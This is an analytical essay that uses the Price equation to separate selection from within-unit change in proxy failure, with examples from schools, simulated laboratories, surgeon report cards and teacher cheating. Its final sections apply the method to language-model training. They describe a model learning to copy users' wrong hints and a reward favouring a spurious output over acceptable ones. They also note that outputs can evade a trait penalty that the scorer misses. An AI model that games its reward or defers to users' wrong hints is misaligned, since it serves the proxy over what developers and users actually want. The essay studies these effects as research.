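Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much the equation can explain. Van Veelen's *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that its generality makes the terms meaningless unless we restrict how fitness may depend on the trait. His 2025 paper develops the argument by showing that there is a family of such equations, one for every statistical model of fitness that includes a constant and the trait. All of them are identities that give the right total change. The original, when written with a slope, is the one that assumes fitness depends linearly on the trait.

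Van Veelen illustrates this with simulated populations of 27,500 parents, whose trait ranges from 0 to 1. In one, the expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of the trait, with no linear effect, but the straight-line version gave a linear slope of 0.984. Adding a squared term gave a linear coefficient of 0.040 and a squared coefficient of 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Both versions added up exactly. He treats a coefficient that changes with the makeup of the population as the sign of a wrong model. If the traits had ranged only from 0 to 0.5, for example, the straight-line slope would have been about 0.5.

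This test works on the housing case if we have data from more than one town. If a second town has the same building programme but its southern schools score 90 and 100 instead of 70 and 80, the slope on score alone falls from 0.032 to 0.019, while the district's coefficient stays at 0.8. The test also rules out the idea that the district's average score attracted families. That idea fits the first town just as well, but the coefficient on average score would have to fall from 0.04 to 0.02 in the second.

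Van Veelen's criticism applies more to the slope than to the covariance. He proves that the covariance is the same under every model in the family, so the selection term of 4 is still a record of which schools grew, and calling it meaningless seems too strong. But it is a mistake to read the slope of 0.032 as the advantage a school gets from an extra point, and the equation does not prevent this mistake.

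In the same anniversary issue of a Royal Society journal, *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defends the equation as a general theory of selection whose main use is not to predict evolution. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) concedes that the equation does not estimate anything unknown or predict the next generation, but rejects the conclusion that it is trivial.

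The housing case supports this modest reading. If building has stopped, selection will add nothing next year, but applying the slope of 0.032 to the new mix of pupils would predict another 3.5 points. In case 1, parents respond to scores at 0.04 per point, so the same kind of forecast gives 4 points and should be about right. The equation describes the past correctly in both towns, but we need to know why pupils moved to decide which forecast to trust.

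Frank agrees that the split is pure algebra. He thinks it takes on a causal meaning when someone treats the coefficients as effects and chooses a counterfactual comparison, which determines what is held fixed. He thinks such choices are always partly subjective, and that much of the field's formal machinery for counterfactuals recovers a point that follows simply from the product rule. In the housing case, holding the schools' scores fixed while their shares change gives 4. Raising one school's score while holding its district fixed does not change its share. Both are correct answers to different questions, and a head teacher deciding whether to pursue a higher score needs the second.

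Okasha and Otsuka describe the conditions under which the terms of the Price equation measure causes. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, which requires only that the trait correlates with fitness, and selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait affects fitness. In the housing case, there is selection *of* high-scoring schools but no selection *for* high scores.

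They argue that even for selection of a trait, measuring the difference it made requires a causal assumption. We have to assume that the units' values would have been the same if every unit had kept its share. The housing case was constructed so that this is true, and selection made a difference of 4. If new pupils had crowded C and D and lowered their scores, keeping the shares fixed would also have prevented the crowding, and the calculation would be wrong.

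The differences made by selection and by within-unit change also may not add up to the total change. In case 3, the average rose by 8. It would have risen by 2 without the shift in shares, so selection made a difference of 6. It would have risen by 5 without the schools' improvement, so improvement made a difference of 3. These differences add up to 9 because both include the cross term of 1, which depends on both causes. The differences add up to the total only if the units' changes are uncorrelated with their relative fitness, as in the housing case, where no school changes.

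To make such assumptions explicit, Okasha and Otsuka draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their basic diagram, a unit's starting value affects both its fitness and its later value, and those two share no other influences. They also describe a gene that doesn't fit this pattern, because it raises fertility but also makes its carriers move somewhere with high radiation, where fewer survive and more of their genes mutate. Since the same behaviour then affects every term, none of the terms measures a separate cause. The housing case fails for a simpler reason, which is that score does not affect share.

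Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that their own examples point to hidden common causes, which they set aside for simplicity. He would base the causal account on partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side. The criticism about hidden causes has some merit, because the diagram shows what would go wrong if a common cause existed but cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of. Derivatives do not obviously avoid this problem. To find how a school's share responds to its score, we first need a formula for the share, and an analyst who left the district out of that formula would differentiate the wrong function.

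An experiment could account for hidden causes without identifying them. A ministry could publish scores in towns chosen at random and withhold them in the others. New housing would be concentrated in high-scoring districts about as often in both groups, so with enough towns, the difference between the groups' average selection terms would show how much of the movement publication caused.

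## Telling gaming from degradation without an agent

Both the selection term and the within-unit term can arise with or without anyone trying to improve the figures, so neither term alone identifies gaming. The first two cases of the four schools seem to fit a simpler rule, that selection effects are unintended and within-unit change is due to gaming. In case 1, parents moved their children and no school changed. In case 2, no child moved, and every school raised its score while its pupils learned less.

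| | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts to raise the measure | A funder who wants good research gives grants to laboratories with long publication lists, and these tend to be the ones with quick, weak methods | A teacher tries out lesson routines and keeps the ones that precede good quiz results, believing that the class has learned more |
| Somebody acts to raise the measure | A manager takes difficult cases off a department's books before the annual figures are due | Teachers drill pupils on the kinds of question that the test contains |

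The Price equation can give the same split whether or not anyone was gaming the measure. In case 1, an education officer who wanted a better average for the town's brochure could have moved places from A and B to C and D, producing exactly the shares that parents' choices produced. In case 2, the within-unit terms could be the same whether teachers drilled their pupils for the test or every school bought a cheap new textbook whose exercises happened to resemble the test and which left out other topics.

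The split narrows the search. If every school's score and learning stayed the same, we can rule out drilling and textbooks and ask why pupils moved. If each school's share of pupils stayed the same, nobody raised the average by getting rid of weak schools. But whether a change was gaming or degradation depends on somebody's reasons, and the split uses only shares and values.

The teacher in the table is a borderline case. She keeps a routine because she takes good quiz results as evidence of learning. If she comes to suspect that the routine teaches nothing but keeps it for the results, she is gaming, even though her lessons and her pupils' scores may be the same as before.

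### A simulation of honest laboratories

The funder's case has a well-known model. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories to find out whether competition for jobs could spread poor methods among scientists who never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of *effort*, e, between 1 and 100, and a level of *power*, W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. In each time step, the following happens:

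1. Each laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e), so careful laboratories start fewer.
2. It picks a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true.
3. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W. A false one gives a positive result with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e), which is lower when effort is higher.
4. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, and each publication earns a point.
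5. The program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods. Each trait that the researchers allow to evolve has a 1% chance of changing slightly as it passes on.

All the laboratories started with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. Each simulation lasted a million time steps, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 runs. The formulas show what a laboratory gains by cutting effort while its power stays at 0.8.

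| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps (proxy) | True papers (target) | False papers (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

A laboratory with minimum effort publishes almost nine times as much as one with an effort of 75. It also publishes a slightly larger number of true findings, because it does more studies, but 88% of its papers are false, compared with 36% for the higher-effort laboratory.

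When Smaldino and McElreath let power evolve and held effort fixed, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so laboratories found support for every hypothesis they tested. Because no real laboratory could get away with that, they also ran the simulation with power fixed at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Effort fell, and the literature filled with false findings.

Suppose that one of 100 laboratories, with an effort of 75, closes, and another, with an effort of 60, founds a new one whose effort mutates to 61. Average effort falls by 0.14. Selection contributes −0.15, from replacing 75 with a copy of 60, and within-unit change contributes +0.01, from the mutation. Mutations raise effort as often as they lower it, except at the limits, and at the lower limit they can only raise it, so the long decline is due to selection. Mutation is still necessary because the laboratories all begin with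 the same effort, and without variation the selection term would stay at zero.

An analyst who treated whole fields of research as the units would classify the same decline as within-unit change. If the analyst also took within-unit change as evidence of gaming, they would accuse the scientists of gaming, although no scientist in the model responds to incentives.

### Replication and a coding error

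Replication should expose weak methods, so Smaldino and McElreath added it to their model under generous assumptions. A laboratory earned half a point for each replication, whatever the result, and lost 100 points if its own finding failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

A smaller model without evolution helped explain this. Half its laboratories had an effort of 75 (careful) and half had 15 (careless). With enough replication, the careful laboratories could earn more on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection and earned the most. Because the highest earner of ten founds each new laboratory, a few lucky careless laboratories can outweigh the careful ones' higher average.

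In another version, the share of studies that were replications began at 1% and could evolve. It rose to about 8%, and Smaldino and McElreath concluded that selection weakly favoured replication. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) describe how an independent programmer rebuilt the model from its written description. The original code had used the starting rate of 1% for every laboratory instead of each laboratory's own rate, so replicating more could not have helped or harmed a laboratory.

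The rate rose because it could not go below zero. The program cut off mutations that would have made it negative but let upward ones take full effect. Apart from chance, the whole trend therefore belongs to the within-unit term. It is a clear example of drift with no agent, which the researchers had mistaken for selection.

With the error corrected, effort still collapsed. The replication rate climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps, then fell again because effort had sunk so low that new findings were rewarded more than replications. In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023), Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error and said that their conclusions were unaffected.

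### Whether real science works this way

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved in five decades, despite repeated calls for larger samples. The figures are compatible both with the model and with scientists knowingly choosing cheap studies. Smaldino and McElreath thought both were probably happening, but that the evidence could not settle the matter.

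Their other evidence was that young researchers' publication lists had grown. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research centre had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, questions how to interpret such figures. If two researchers who each write five papers alone start adding each other as authors, both will list ten without doing any more work.

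Leibel's main analysis covers the first ten years of publishing for about 90,000 researchers at Western institutions in five fields. Those who began in 2011–2014 had 22% to 46% more papers, depending on the field, than those who began in 1996–1999, but each paper had 39% to 62% more authors. With credit divided among the authors, output rose 8% in chemistry and materials science, fell 9% in the life sciences and showed no significant change elsewhere. The rise in chemistry disappeared under other reasonable methods.

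This makes longer publication lists weaker evidence for the model, in which careless laboratories win by producing far more papers. It doesn't refute the model, because Leibel did not measure how reliable the papers were and, in the main analysis, included only people who kept publishing for at least ten years. It also shows that the proxy can rise within units through collaboration. Some researchers may collaborate to lengthen their lists, but modern research also needs more kinds of work, and the internet makes that work easier to share.

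Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, challenge the model's assumption that effort does not improve the choice of hypothesis. In their version, a laboratory with minimum effort picks hypotheses that have a 1% chance of being true. Doubling that effort raises the chance to 13%, and greater effort brings it close to 25%. In simulations, effort rose and false positives stayed rare. But when every laboratory could, without extra effort, pick hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, effort collapsed as before.

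When a fairly careful laboratory becomes slightly less careful, it picks worse hypotheses but still tests them strictly, so it gets fewer positive results and publishes less. A laboratory that declared everything true would publish the most, but methods in the model change in small steps, and the first steps in that direction reduce publication. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, and where a field begins determines which one it reaches. The good outcome also requires methods that can keep false positives rare enough, and replication can help sustain it.

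Selection on a proxy can improve or damage the target, depending on how the two are related among the existing units. Other studies have changed the model's setting. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) reproduced the original decline and then simulated random audits as a remedy. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) presents a model in which both authors and evaluators adapt.

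### The theory of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that selection and incentives are two forms of one process. Whenever a person or process rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy, they say, this creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. Their first example is colonial Hanoi, where French officials in 1902 paid for dead rats and later for their tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some people bred rats for the reward.

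The theory requires that the proxy have consequences for whatever it measures, and that some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. Neither condition requires anyone to understand the system. If the units are passive, random variation will eventually produce one that scores well without serving the goal, and selection will spread it. John and colleagues call the units "agents" even when they are patterns of connections in a brain, so their term covers much of what is called agentless here.

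For selection, we can state the claim more exactly. Suppose shares respond to the proxy in a straight line, and let k be the slope of the target on the proxy across units. The target's selection term is then k times the proxy's, so the gap's is

(1 − k) × the proxy's selection term

Selection that raises the average proxy widens the gap if k is below 1, as in case 1, where k was −0.4. If schools with higher scores were ahead by even more in learning, k would be above 1 and the gap would shrink. So "whenever" is too strong if the pressure means a widening gap, though k will often be below 1, partly because luck affects the proxy.

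No such formula covers incentives, because the result depends on what units can do and how much effort it takes. John and colleagues suspect that useless ways of raising a proxy often take less effort than useful ones, and that complicated systems have more of these useless ways. They admit that nobody has rigorously tested the link with complexity.

The theory is also hard to refute, because when a proxy stays close to its goal, defenders of the theory can say that some constraint counteracted the pressure. John and colleagues do name such constraints in advance, for example competition that punishes a company whose managers chase useless indicators. That makes the theory testable when the constraint can be measured separately, but a constraint proposed only after the result is known doesn't explain that result.

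A related difficulty is deciding what the goal is. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that taking drugs reflects an addict's preferences, so the brain's signals of value would match what the person wants. John and colleagues reply that this view assumes from the start that the signals cannot fail. Their own view needs a separate standard of what is good for the person. Such a standard is easier to supply for the Hanoi rat bounty, which was meant to reduce the number of rats.

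They also accept that a proxy can inflate and remain useful. If every teacher adds ten points to every grade, the gap between grades and knowledge widens by ten points, but an employer comparing applicants from the same year can choose as well as before.

Treating selection and incentives as one process explains why similar failures occur in peacocks and in ministries. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because an audit that deters a dishonest teacher would not affect how selection acts on peacocks.

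### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" on coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. New York released death rates for each hospital from December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992, and Pennsylvania released both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that the databases don't record, so they could still improve their rates by turning away the worst cases.

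Suppose that 50 mildly ill and 50 severely ill patients have surgery each year, with death rates of 1% and 7%, so 4% of them die. Surgeons then turn away 30 of the severely ill patients. These 30 get a less effective treatment, and 12% of them die. The death rate after surgery falls from 4% to 2.7%. This fall is all selection if the units are the two kinds of patient, but all within-unit change if the units are surgeons, even if no surgeon has become any better at operating. Expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 4 to 5.5.

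In *Is More Information Better*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this pattern in records from Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people. Earlier studies had found large improvements in New York but counted only patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone over 65 who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so they assumed report cards would not change who arrived. About 16% of these patients had bypass surgery in 1994.

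Dranove and colleagues compared changes in New York from 1991 and Pennsylvania from 1993 with changes in other states over the same years. After the report cards appeared, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, relative to the other states. The total number of operations and costs rose, but heart attack patients fared worse, especially the sicker ones. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

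Patients could have caused some of the movement by choosing different hospitals. Patients with similar degrees of illness did become more concentrated in the same hospitals, which suggests that patients and hospitals were better matched. But a patient who switches from one New York hospital to another doesn't change the average illness of surgical patients in the state, so the state average helps separate patients' choices of hospital from surgeons' choices of patient. The design still depends on nothing else having changed differently in those two states at the same time.

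The records also cannot show why a surgeon refused a patient. Some surgeons may have honestly judged surgery too risky. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said that it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill. If these answers are accurate, many surgeons were gaming the measure through selection.

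### Teachers who changed answers

Cheating on school tests is within-unit gaming. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for it in Chicago's public schools. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat*, a digest from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they used Iowa Test results for pupils in grades 3 to 7 (mostly aged 8 to 13). It also reports that teachers in California could receive a merit payment of up to $25,000 for large improvements in scores, and that some states had made the entire staff of failing schools reapply for their jobs.

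Jacob and Levitt's method combined two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year, followed by an unusually small rise or a fall the next. This is not enough by itself, because regression to the mean produces the same pattern after a lucky year. The second was unusual patterns in the answer sheets. If a teacher fills in or corrects answers after the test, many pupils may have the same block of answers, or pupils may miss easy questions and get the hardest ones right. Luck rarely produces both signs in the same class.

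Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They emphasized "bright line rules", which attach a reward or penalty to a fixed score.

If 5% of classrooms gained 10 points by cheating, the average would rise by only half a point. An honest improvement of half a point in every classroom would give the same within-unit term. Telling cheating from honest improvement requires looking at how the change varies between classrooms and at the test answers. Counting pupils as units would still show only within-unit change, because the same pupils are present.

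### Further tests

No single test in the table identifies gaming with certainty. "Fast trial and error" in the last column means a unit can try, keep and discard many ways of working between two measurements.

| Test | Result that suggests gaming | Other possible cause | If trial and error is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The gap widens before turnover could have caused it | A new textbook or an easier test | Fails, unless the change came before any feedback |
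| Thresholds | Too few units just below a line and too many just above it | Honest rechecking of borderline results | Fails |
| Unannounced audit | The score rises but the audit result does not | Selection, or a narrow textbook | Still finds the gap, but not its cause |
| Lower stakes | The gap soon shrinks | Something else changed at the same time | Fails |
| Split one level down | Members who would lower the average have gone | They left for their own reasons | Needs records of discarded attempts |
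| Records of reasoning | Someone planned an action for its effect on the measure | The record is misleading | Still works if people made the decisions |

The timing test is useful even without a full split, because turnover limits how large the selection term can be. The selection term cannot exceed the total share gained by the units that grew, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest starting values. In case 1, C and D gained a combined share of 0.2 and scores ranged from 50 to 80, so selection could have raised the average by at most 6 points. If the average had risen by 9, at least 3 points would have come from changes within schools. In the simulation, one laboratory in 100 closes at each step, so selection can lower average effort by at most 0.99 per step.

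A fast change rules out slow selection but not an accident such as a new textbook. Timing is better evidence of foresight if units change after an announcement but before anyone has received a reward or seen a result. Blind trial and error needs feedback, so a school that rewrites its lessons the week after a ministry announces a new test is probably anticipating the test. It may have good reasons to do so, if the test covers something pupils ought to know.

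For the threshold test, suppose that about 20 schools in a town would normally score 48 or 49, and another 20 would score 50 or 51. Schools below 50 lose money. If 8 schools score in the lower group and 32 in the upper, about 12 have probably moved across the line. If the rule had closed schools below 50 and left the others alone, the lower group would be empty but the upper one would still have about 20. So an excess above the line is better evidence of a response to the rule than a shortage below it. The response need not be dishonest, since examiners may recheck papers near the line more carefully and correct real errors.

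An unannounced audit should measure the target in a way that nobody could have prepared for. If pupils' scores rise but audited learning does not, the extra points were specific to the test. A supervised retest is a weaker check, but it will expose altered answer sheets, because pupils keep their knowledge and lose their teacher's corrections. It may miss drilling, because pupils can use a memorised method twice. Neither check can establish intent, and once schools expect an audit, they may start preparing for it too.

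Lowering the stakes tests whether a behaviour depends on them. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores*, a 2012 post on the blog Healthcare Economist, notes that surgeons have less reason to select patients when report cards are unpublished, and concludes from two studies that selection appears when the results are public. If a state stopped publication and surgeons began accepting severe cases again, that would be good evidence that publication had led them to avoid those cases.

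The effects of selection usually persist after the selection stops. If the simulated laboratories stopped competing on publications, their effort would drift at random and recover only very slowly, because the careful laboratories would already have gone. But a persistent gap doesn't prove that nobody was gaming. A teacher who has spent ten years drilling pupils may carry on from habit or no longer know another way to teach.

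Applying the Price equation one level down, to the pupils within a school, shows how the school's average moved. If it rose because weak pupils left, the next step is to find out who decided they should leave, and when. If most left in the month before the test and returned afterwards, illness is an unlikely explanation.

Records of people's reasoning are the most direct evidence of intent, which matters because gaming by definition involves an expectation about the measure. Emails, minutes and refusal letters from the time are better than later interviews, since people may forget their reasons or make excuses. A record can establish gaming even when its effect was too small to see in the averages. A lack of records is much weaker evidence against gaming, particularly if people knew someone might read what they wrote.

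Fast trial and error makes several of these tests useless because it can produce the same patterns as planning. Suppose the teacher with the quizzes gives one every day and drops any routine that doesn't raise the results. She could try more than a hundred routines between two annual tests, so the gap could widen before any pupil changed school. If she stopped experimenting once her class reached the pass mark, results would collect just above it. If keeping up the routines took extra work, she might drop them once nobody looked at quiz results any more.

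Her routines would then be better units than her class. A log of every routine she tried, with its quiz result and an independent measure of learning, would show whether the gap between the two grew because she kept some routines and discarded others. If the log left out the discarded routines, it would show only the annual change in her class, which would look the same if a teacher had studied the test and planned for it. Her notes might show which had happened, but a computer program that automatically kept the best-scoring routines would leave no record of reasons, and an investigator would have to ask why somebody chose that score for it.

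## Applying the split to a model's outputs during training

Reinforcement learning resembles the computer program that kept the best-scoring routines, with completions in place of routines and a grader in place of the quiz. To apply the Price equation, we can treat each pair of a prompt (the text given to the model) and a completion as a unit, whose share is the probability of drawing that pair.

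Suppose the question "Is 91 a prime number?" makes up 1% of the prompts, and the model answers "No, it is 7 × 13" with probability 0.2. This prompt-completion pair then has a share of 0.002. If a training step raises the probability to 0.3, the share becomes 0.003 and the relative fitness, w, is 1.5. As long as the mix of prompts stays the same, w is the completion's new probability divided by its old one. The probabilities of all completions to one prompt add up to 1, so a completion can gain share only from other completions to the same prompt. Selection between groups is therefore zero in the two-level equation with prompts as the groups.

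Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for this population. A trait here is anything that we can score for each pair, such as the length of the answer or whether it agrees with the user. If s is a pair's score and T is the average score, then

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E(wΔs)

When the score depends only on the text, Δs is zero. For example, "No, it is 7 × 13" has the same length and is equally correct whichever checkpoint produced it. The within-unit term is therefore zero, leaving ΔT = Cov(w, s), so training can change the average score only by changing how often each text appears.

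This result requires a fixed scoring rule. If another language model does the scoring and its developers update it between the two dates, Δs is no longer zero, just as an easier test raised every school's score. The equation also needs a closed population, so every completion that is possible after the step must have been possible before it. A language model normally gives every text some probability, but many systems choose only among the most probable next words. This can reduce a completion's probability to exactly zero, so completions could enter or leave the population. Soubki and colleagues turned off such restrictions in their experiments with language models.

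Other traits come from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Training can change the activations a given text produces, so Δs may not be zero for these traits.

Frank applies the equation to learning with a different population, one of alternative settings of the model's parameters. He writes each learning step as a force multiplied by a metric, plus bias and noise. The force is the slope of performance on the settings. In a population, the metric is the variance of the settings, so force times metric is the slope-times-variance form of the selection term. The bias comes from the within-unit term and includes momentum, some algorithms' tendency to keep moving in the direction of earlier steps. Ordinary training has only one setting at a time, so other measures of how far to move replace the variance. Frank calls this a notational partition, not an empirical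 hypothesis, so the arithmetic does not settle whether gradient descent, the usual way to adjust a model in small steps, is a kind of natural selection.

### Estimating the selection term

Nobody can list every completion that a language model might produce, so Soubki and colleagues estimate the selection term from samples. For two checkpoints, the procedure is:

1. Draw completions from the earlier checkpoint and score each one for the trait.
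2. Run both checkpoints over the same completions and record the probability that each assigns to them. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.
3. Divide the later probability by the earlier one to get w.
4. Take the average of w times s and subtract the average of w times the average of s.

The true average of w is 1, but a sample's average will differ slightly, so step 4 uses the sample average. To check the estimate, the researchers drew new completions from both checkpoints and measured the change in the trait directly.

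The method works best when the checkpoints are close together. If they differ a lot, a few completions can dominate the result. Suppose 511 completions have a w of 0.5 and one has a w of 256.5. The average is 1, as it should be, but that one completion has half the total weight. The effective sample size, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², is about 4 instead of 512. When Soubki and colleagues compared successive checkpoints in one experiment, the effective sample size was between 369 and 485 out of 512. In another, they compared checkpoints three updates apart at the start of training, and the effective sample size fell to between 6 and 12.

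They first tried the calculation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. They trained the table for 2,000 updates with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares several answers to one prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated. Hidden quality plays the same role here as the district did in the housing case.

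The calculated curve matched the observed one exactly, as expected, because the researchers knew every share and every trait. When they estimated the change from samples instead, using at least 64 per update, the estimate for the whole run was within about 0.005 of the true change, on a scale from 0 to 1. With fewer samples, the error reached 0.024.

### Copying hints

The next experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Each prompt contained an arithmetic question with four possible answers and, except in one set of runs, a hint from the user such as "My guess is B". The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times.

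To measure copying, the researchers used 512 separate questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. If the right answer is A and the hints suggest B and C, the score is how often the model answers B when the hint is B, minus how often it answers B when the hint is C. A model that always copies the hint scores 1, and a model that ignores it scores 0, even if bad arithmetic often leads it to B.

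When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up copying almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the final effect was close to zero. The researchers estimated the selection term for each version of the questions, subtracted one estimate from the other, and summed the differences over the 100 updates. In every condition, the total was within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over the three runs.

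The pattern makes sense if the model often can't do the sums. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing, while copying one that is right a quarter of the time earns no more than guessing.

Soubki and colleagues call this copying a hitchhiker trait because the reward depends only on correctness. But copying produced correct answers during training, so it affected the reward, unlike the trait in the table. We could equally call it a shortcut.

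A completion can have a high w without having earned a reward. Every hint in the test questions was wrong, so copying would have earned nothing, yet the copied answers gained share. The same set of numbers determines the model's answers to all prompts, so rewards on the training questions also changed its answers to the test questions. The selection term measures which completions became more probable, but the cause may be something other than a reward for those completions, just as the schools grew because of a housing estate.

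### Traits inside the model

To study internal traits, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school-level word problems. They read its activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents them as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They followed 15 of the 32,768 features. Before training, five of these had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers that the researchers found, five had the strongest negative correlations, and five had almost none. The researchers did not need to know what any feature meant.

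The model processes text in layers. The researchers read the features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same features and the within-unit term was zero by design. Over 20 updates, features that had been associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that had been associated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's answers kept improving afterwards.

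For the ten features that had been correlated with correctness, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, and regressing one on the other gave a slope of 1.02. Exact agreement would give 1 for both. Because the Price equation is an identity, these figures are evidence about the sampling method, not the theory. They suggest that 512 completions per update are enough for a model of this size.

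The researchers then repeated the experiment but trained all 24 layers, so the same text could produce different features before and after an update. The within-unit term was on average 55% as large as the total change for features that had been associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for those that had been associated with wrong answers. For feature 27505, the selection and within-unit terms had opposite signs over the first three updates.

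| Feature 27505, first three updates | Selection term | Within-unit term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +0.097 | −0.143 | −0.046 |
| Run 2 | +0.106 | −0.157 | −0.051 |
| Run 3 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.057 |

Texts that strongly activated this feature gained share during training, but each text activated it less than before. Someone who saw only the total change would wrongly think that training had selected against the feature.

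These figures come from a more direct method than the four steps above. The researchers drew 512 new completions from each checkpoint and calculated three averages:

- the earlier checkpoint's activation on its own completions, Σ q z
- the earlier checkpoint's activation on the later checkpoint's completions, Σ q′z
- the later checkpoint's activation on its own completions, Σ q′z′

In the schools example, Σ q′z did not describe a real population, but for a language model researchers can measure it directly by running the old model over the new model's outputs. The selection term is then Σ q′z − Σ qz, and the within-unit term is Σ q′z′ − Σ q′z. This direct method is safer than the four-step method when checkpoints are far apart. In one run, for a feature with almost no initial correlation, the four-step method gave a selection term of +0.009, while the direct method gave −0.042.

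The negative within-unit term has two possible explanations. The model may have stopped responding to what the feature represented, or it may now represent the same thing with a different pattern of activations, which the old autoencoder misses. The second would be a change in measurement rather than in the trait. Soubki and colleagues say that tracking the same trait may require refitting the scorer at each checkpoint. Freezing the early layers avoids the problem, but they admit this may be impractical in real training.

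The researchers' models are also small, and their training runs are short. The method needs the later checkpoint, so it accounts for past changes and does not forecast future ones. To reduce an unwanted trait, the researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. The trait's scorer would then become part of the proxy, and completions would escape the penalty if they showed the trait in a form the scorer misses.

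### Three outputs under stronger selection

Selection among the same outputs can first raise the target and then lower it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The target is how acceptable an output really is. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that raises the reward without making the output better.

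Developers often train a model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output distributions differ. The optimal model gives each output its starting probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Selection for high-reward outputs is therefore stronger when λ is smaller.

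| | Acceptability (target) | Reward (proxy) | Starting probability | Probability at λ = 0.02 | Probability at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.899 | 0.310 |
| Output 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Output 3 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.690 |
| Average acceptability | | | 0.743 | 0.850 | 0.555 |
| Average reward | | | 0.552 | 0.622 | 0.634 |

At λ = 0.02, training almost eliminates the mediocre output 2, and most of its probability goes to output 1. Output 3 has a relative fitness of about 5, compared with about 1.8 for output 1, but it started out so rare that it still does little damage. At λ = 0.005, output 3 takes over. As λ approaches zero, its probability approaches 1 and average acceptability falls toward 0.4.

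No output changed in any of these cases, so selection accounts for all of the movement. The selection term for acceptability is +0.107 at the larger λ and −0.188 at the smaller one. For the proxy gap (reward minus acceptability), the term is −0.037 at the larger λ and +0.270 at the smaller one.

In the starting mix, acceptability rises by about 1.95 for each unit of reward. A slope above 1 would mean that selection narrows the gap if probabilities changed linearly with reward, but here they change exponentially, so the highest reward counts for far more. Output 3's reward is only 0.02 above output 1's, but at λ = 0.005 this difference multiplies its odds relative to output 1 by about 55.

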